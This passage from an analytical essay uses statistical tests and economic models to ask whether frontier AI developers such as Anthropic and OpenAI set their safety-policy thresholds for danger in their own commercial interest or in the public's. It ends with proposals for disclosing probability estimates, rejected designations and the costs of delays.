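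A prospectus is a poor substitute because it covers what investors could lose (aH), not what everyone could lose (H). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes a similar complaint and calls for a second prospectus about risks to the public. A second prospectus would help, though a developer's account of the harm wouldn't be independent.

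A threshold set for society should change when there is new evidence about harm or about what the public would lose from a restriction, not just because a launch is near or the company is about to sell shares. A change after a rival's release is harder to interpret, since the release can justify a higher threshold on public as well as commercial grounds.

At least four of Anthropic's eight policy revisions up to July 2026 took effect within eight days before it introduced a model, which looks suspicious at first. Version 2.0 came a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version 2.2 eight days before Claude Opus 4, version 3.1 five days before Claude Mythos Preview, and version 3.3 two days before the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

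If Anthropic introduced a model every two months and revised its policy on random days, it would have at least four such coincidences only 1.4% of the time. If it introduced one every month, the figure would be 14%. Both figures are too low, because the eight-day window was chosen after the dates were known.

But these revisions added and clarified rules as well as loosening them. And a developer may review its policy before a launch because that is when it has new test results. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic began drafting each revision and what prompted it.

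**What happens to approved models.** Researchers who study discrimination can judge a decision-maker's threshold by the results of its decisions. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces this "outcome test" to the economist Gary Becker and explains that it was meant to avoid a weakness of comparing approval rates, which is that the groups may differ in ways the researcher can't see.

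Suppose society's cutoff for approving an AI model is a 1% chance that it has a dangerous capability. If retesting shows that 10% of the models a developer only just approved have that capability, the developer's threshold is too lax.

The average risk of all the models a developer has approved can mislead outsiders about its cutoff, because it includes models that were not "only just" approved. Suppose two developers both designate models at a 5% probability of danger. The first has approved three models with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 4%, an average of 1.4%. The second has approved three with probabilities of 3%, 4% and 4.5%, an average of 3.8%. Judged by these averages, the second developer looks almost three times as careless, although both have the same cutoff. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

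Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, reduced the problem by estimating the decision-maker's thresholds and the distribution of risks together. They applied their method to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, a far larger sample than anyone will have of frontier models, and found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results in practice.

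Another approach is to compare only cases where the decision-maker was indifferent between the two choices. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* shows that this comparison can reveal when a decision-maker isn't ranking cases by an accurate prediction of the outcome that should matter. A developer could fail a test like this because it favoured its own interests or because its capability tests were bad.

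Comparing the right cases can still mislead if the decision-maker properly cares about something besides the outcome. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2024) shows that outcome tests are logically invalid under a flexible model of decisions, in which choices depend less strictly on the outcome. AI developers seem to fit this model, because L varies from one product to another. Suppose a developer counts everyone's costs, and a needless restriction on its flagship would cost the public ten times as much as one on a minor model. If its cutoff for the flagship is 5%, its cutoff for the minor model should be about 0.5%. A researcher who compared the two would find that narrowly approved flagships were more often dangerous, and might wrongly conclude that the developer was protecting its sales.

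The test would also be unreliable with a small sample. If an outsider could retest six close calls, there would be a 53% chance that none of the models were dangerous even if the developer's cutoff were 10%, ten times society's 1%. If the developer used the correct 1% cutoff, there would still be a 6% chance that at least one was dangerous.

The clearest evidence would come from a change that affects only the developer's own costs. A new liability law is the best candidate, because it raises a without changing the harm to society. With a social ratio of 999 and b at 10%, raising a from 1% to 5% would lower a self-interested developer's cutoff from about 1% to 0.2%, while a developer that already counted everyone's costs would stay at 0.1%. The extra legal risk of keeping quiet during a share sale works the same way.

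Developers usually release a model across the United States at once, so a state law wouldn't leave an unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could instead compare developers by wealth, since new liability should matter more to a company with $131 billion than to one that would go bankrupt in any case. Developers might also tighten their thresholds before the law took effect, or because they had learned something about the harm from the debate.

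Pairs of products are less suitable because the harm can differ as well as the commercial incentives. For example, Google DeepMind has different commercial reasons to restrict Gemini and Gemma, but the harm also differs because Gemma's weights are public.

### What a dozen revisions can show

Counting how often developers loosen their frameworks is a weak test when there are few revisions. Suppose an outsider has 12 revisions, each clearly looser or clearly stricter. If the two directions were equally likely, 9 or more revisions would be looser 7.3% of the time, and 10 or more would be looser 1.9% of the time. The outsider would therefore need at least 10 looser revisions to reject equal odds at the usual 5% level.

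Such a test would often miss a real tendency. If each revision has a 70% chance of loosening a developer's rules, the test will detect the tendency only 25% of the time, because it requires at least 10 of the 12 revisions to be looser. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 40 revisions.

Of the nine changes coded in the comparison of firms, seven were looser and two were stricter. A split at least that lopsided towards loosening would occur by chance 9% of the time. However, seven of the nine changes come from a single OpenAI document, and changes that a company makes together aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than nine.

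Running more tests doesn't solve the problem, because it makes a false positive more likely. An outsider who checked five developers for a response to four kinds of business event would run 20 tests. Even if no developer responded to any of these events, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level, assuming the tests were independent.

A significant result still wouldn't prove self-interest. A careful developer might start with strict rules because it knows little, then relax them as it learns which dangers are unlikely. Most of its revisions would then loosen the rules, even if it weighed everyone's costs. The reasons for each change, and the evidence available at the time, are more informative than the number of changes that loosened the rules.

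### Companies with a duty to the public

One reply is that some developers aren't supposed to follow their private ratio. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

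Such a duty can be modelled as a weight, w, on a dollar of cost to anyone else, compared with a dollar of the developer's own. The developer's ratio becomes

K × [a + w(1 − a)] / [b + w(1 − b)].

The table again uses a social ratio of 999 and an a of 1%.

| Weight on other people's costs (w) | Cutoff if b is 10% | Cutoff if b is 200% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
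| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When the developer bears only 10% of the loss, a little concern for others removes most of the bias, because others bear nearly all of the harm. Fierce competition makes the same concern much less effective. If the developer gives others a weight of 10% and b is 200%, its cutoff is still 17 times society's.

Anthropic's stated standard is higher than that. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Read literally, that puts w at 100%. The policy also requires each risk report to explain whether, and why, Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks.

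The aim is easy to satisfy, though, because it compares total benefits with total costs. Suppose a model would bring the world $10 billion in benefits and has a 20% chance of being able to cause $20 billion of expected damage. Safeguards costing $100 million would halve that damage.

| Choice | Benefits | Expected damage | Cost of safeguards | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | $10 billion | $4 billion | None | $6 billion |
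| Release with safeguards | $10 billion | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $7.9 billion |

Both choices meet the aim, but leaving out the safeguards costs society $1.9 billion. Society would want the safeguards at any probability above 1%, while benefits would exceed costs without them at any probability below 50%. A developer could therefore keep a promise that benefits will exceed costs while using a K of 1, even if the social ratio were 99. Anthropic's specific promises, such as maintaining its biological safeguards, are more demanding.

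It is also unclear who would make Anthropic give the public's interests the right weight. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the weight would depend mainly on the founders' values, which outsiders can't observe.

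Anthropic's own documents don't settle whether a threshold was set for private interests either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has obvious reasons to play this down to investors and to stress the public interest in a safety policy.

A developer's conduct would reveal most about its motives where it is least likely to be held liable. Expected liability may be lower in biology than in cybersecurity, because it may be much harder to prove that a chatbot helped to design a pathogen than to trace a cyberattack through a company's logs. Heavy spending on biological safeguards would then be some evidence that the developer set its threshold for the public interest. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. But a bioweapons scandal could ruin the company even without proof that would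 stand up in court, so a selfish firm might have done the same.

### What the law requires and which disclosures would help

The present rules focus on procedures and accidents. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compared them in a paper for a June conference:

| Rules | What developers must do | Deadlines for reporting incidents |
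|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and implement a similar framework | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Define measurable risk tiers, and estimate when models may pass the highest | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches |

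The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. None of the requirements Zhang and colleagues describe would make a developer publish its probability of danger, the cost of a delay, or a designation it considered and rejected.

The companies already have some of this information. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that justification fail. But it published no probabilities for Astra.

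It would help most if developers recorded a probability before each decision. If OpenAI had recorded 30% for Astra and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the range for K would shrink from 1–99 to 2.3–32. Outsiders could also identify the close calls needed for a proper outcome test.

Rejected designations are nearly as useful, because only a refusal to designate gives an upper bound on K. If OpenAI had also declined to rate a comparable model Critical at a probability of 10%, the range for K would narrow to between 2.3 and 9. Developers have more reason to publicise the precautions they take than the ones they reject. Without a rule requiring disclosure of both, outsiders will mostly collect lower bounds and may overestimate developers' caution.

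The cost of each delay would help to determine b. A developer should state how much profit it expected at the time to lose from the delay, and how much of that would go to competitors. Nobody outside the company can estimate the competitors' share well, and it is needed to distinguish a loss to society from a loss to the firm.

Outside reviewers could check sensitive figures without publishing them. Anthropic already promises to show reviewers its risk reports with only legally necessary redactions, and it bars reviewers with a financial stake in the company. Reviewers must comment on its reasoning and on whether the redactions matter to any disagreement, but they aren't required to address whether commercial costs influenced a decision. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. Weil sees a conflict of interest whenever developers pick their own auditors, and the trust's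 approval only partly removes it.

Developers have good reason to resist keeping such records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety practices makes it hard to establish who is liable when AI causes harm, and proposes comprehensive safety documentation. So a memo that put the danger at 10% would help a plaintiff after a disaster, and company lawyers might tell staff not to write one. A law could require developers to file the figures with a regulator before each release and publish them two years later, though they might still come out in court.

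A developer could also record whatever probability suited it, but retesting would eventually expose this. If a developer recorded 0.5% for each of 30 models and those estimates were accurate, there would be only about a 1% chance that better tests would later find the dangerous capability in two or more of them. However, it would take years to accumulate 30 models, and the retesting would have to be good enough to find what the developer had missed.
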